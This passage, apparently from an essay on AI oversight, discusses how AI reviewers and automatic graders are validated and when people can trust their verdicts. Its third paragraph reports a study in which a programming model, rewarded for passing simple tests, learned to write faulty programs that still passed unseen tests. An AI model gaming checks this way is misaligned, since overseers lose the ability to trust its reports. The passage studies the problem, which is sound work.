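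The 2026 experiment ran into this difficulty. The reviewing agent that Kirgis and colleagues provided never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors later named. But it listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents writing the papers added caveats when they should have started again. The human authors knew which objections were fatal. Because both papers were bad, the researchers also could not tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or rejected everything. Giving it a mix of strong and weak papers would help to settle that.

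Verdicts are easier to test than criticism. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automatic grader for the GDPval tasks. It agreed with professionals 66 per cent of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. They still do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, uses the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in place of expert graders to compare AI work with an expert's on GDPval tasks. The 66 per cent figure does not measure how often this model agrees with professionals, because it comes from a different grader.

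Both measures of a checker depend on cases where people can tell who is right, so nobody can use them to measure how it does on answers beyond every expert. There it may fail more often or miss new kinds of mistake. Developers can make a checker less reliable by training the stronger AI to satisfy it. Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model for passing two simple tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that also passed tests it had never seen. The cut-off problems may have exaggerated that effect, but even without them, training would reward the model for getting faulty programs past the tests. A checker's approval is therefore better evidence if the checker was not used in training.

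Whether people rely on an AI tool's judgment or their own depends on what the tool gives them. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare short and full versions of stories to find out how many of the shortened ones still contained the answer. Anyone can check whether GPT-4o was right about one of those stories, so the reader's own judgment still counts, and the tool has mostly saved time. The same is true when an AI reviewer points to a table that contradicts the text.

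Someone who accepts a bare score, by contrast, is relying on the tool, and so on the people who chose the test cases, decided what counted as agreement and assumed that the results would hold for harder work. That is closer to trusting a laboratory's reputation than to checking its results, and outsiders must still decide whether to believe the people who test the checkers. Some of those people may work for the company whose AI is being examined, and an outsider can find that out without any technical knowledge.
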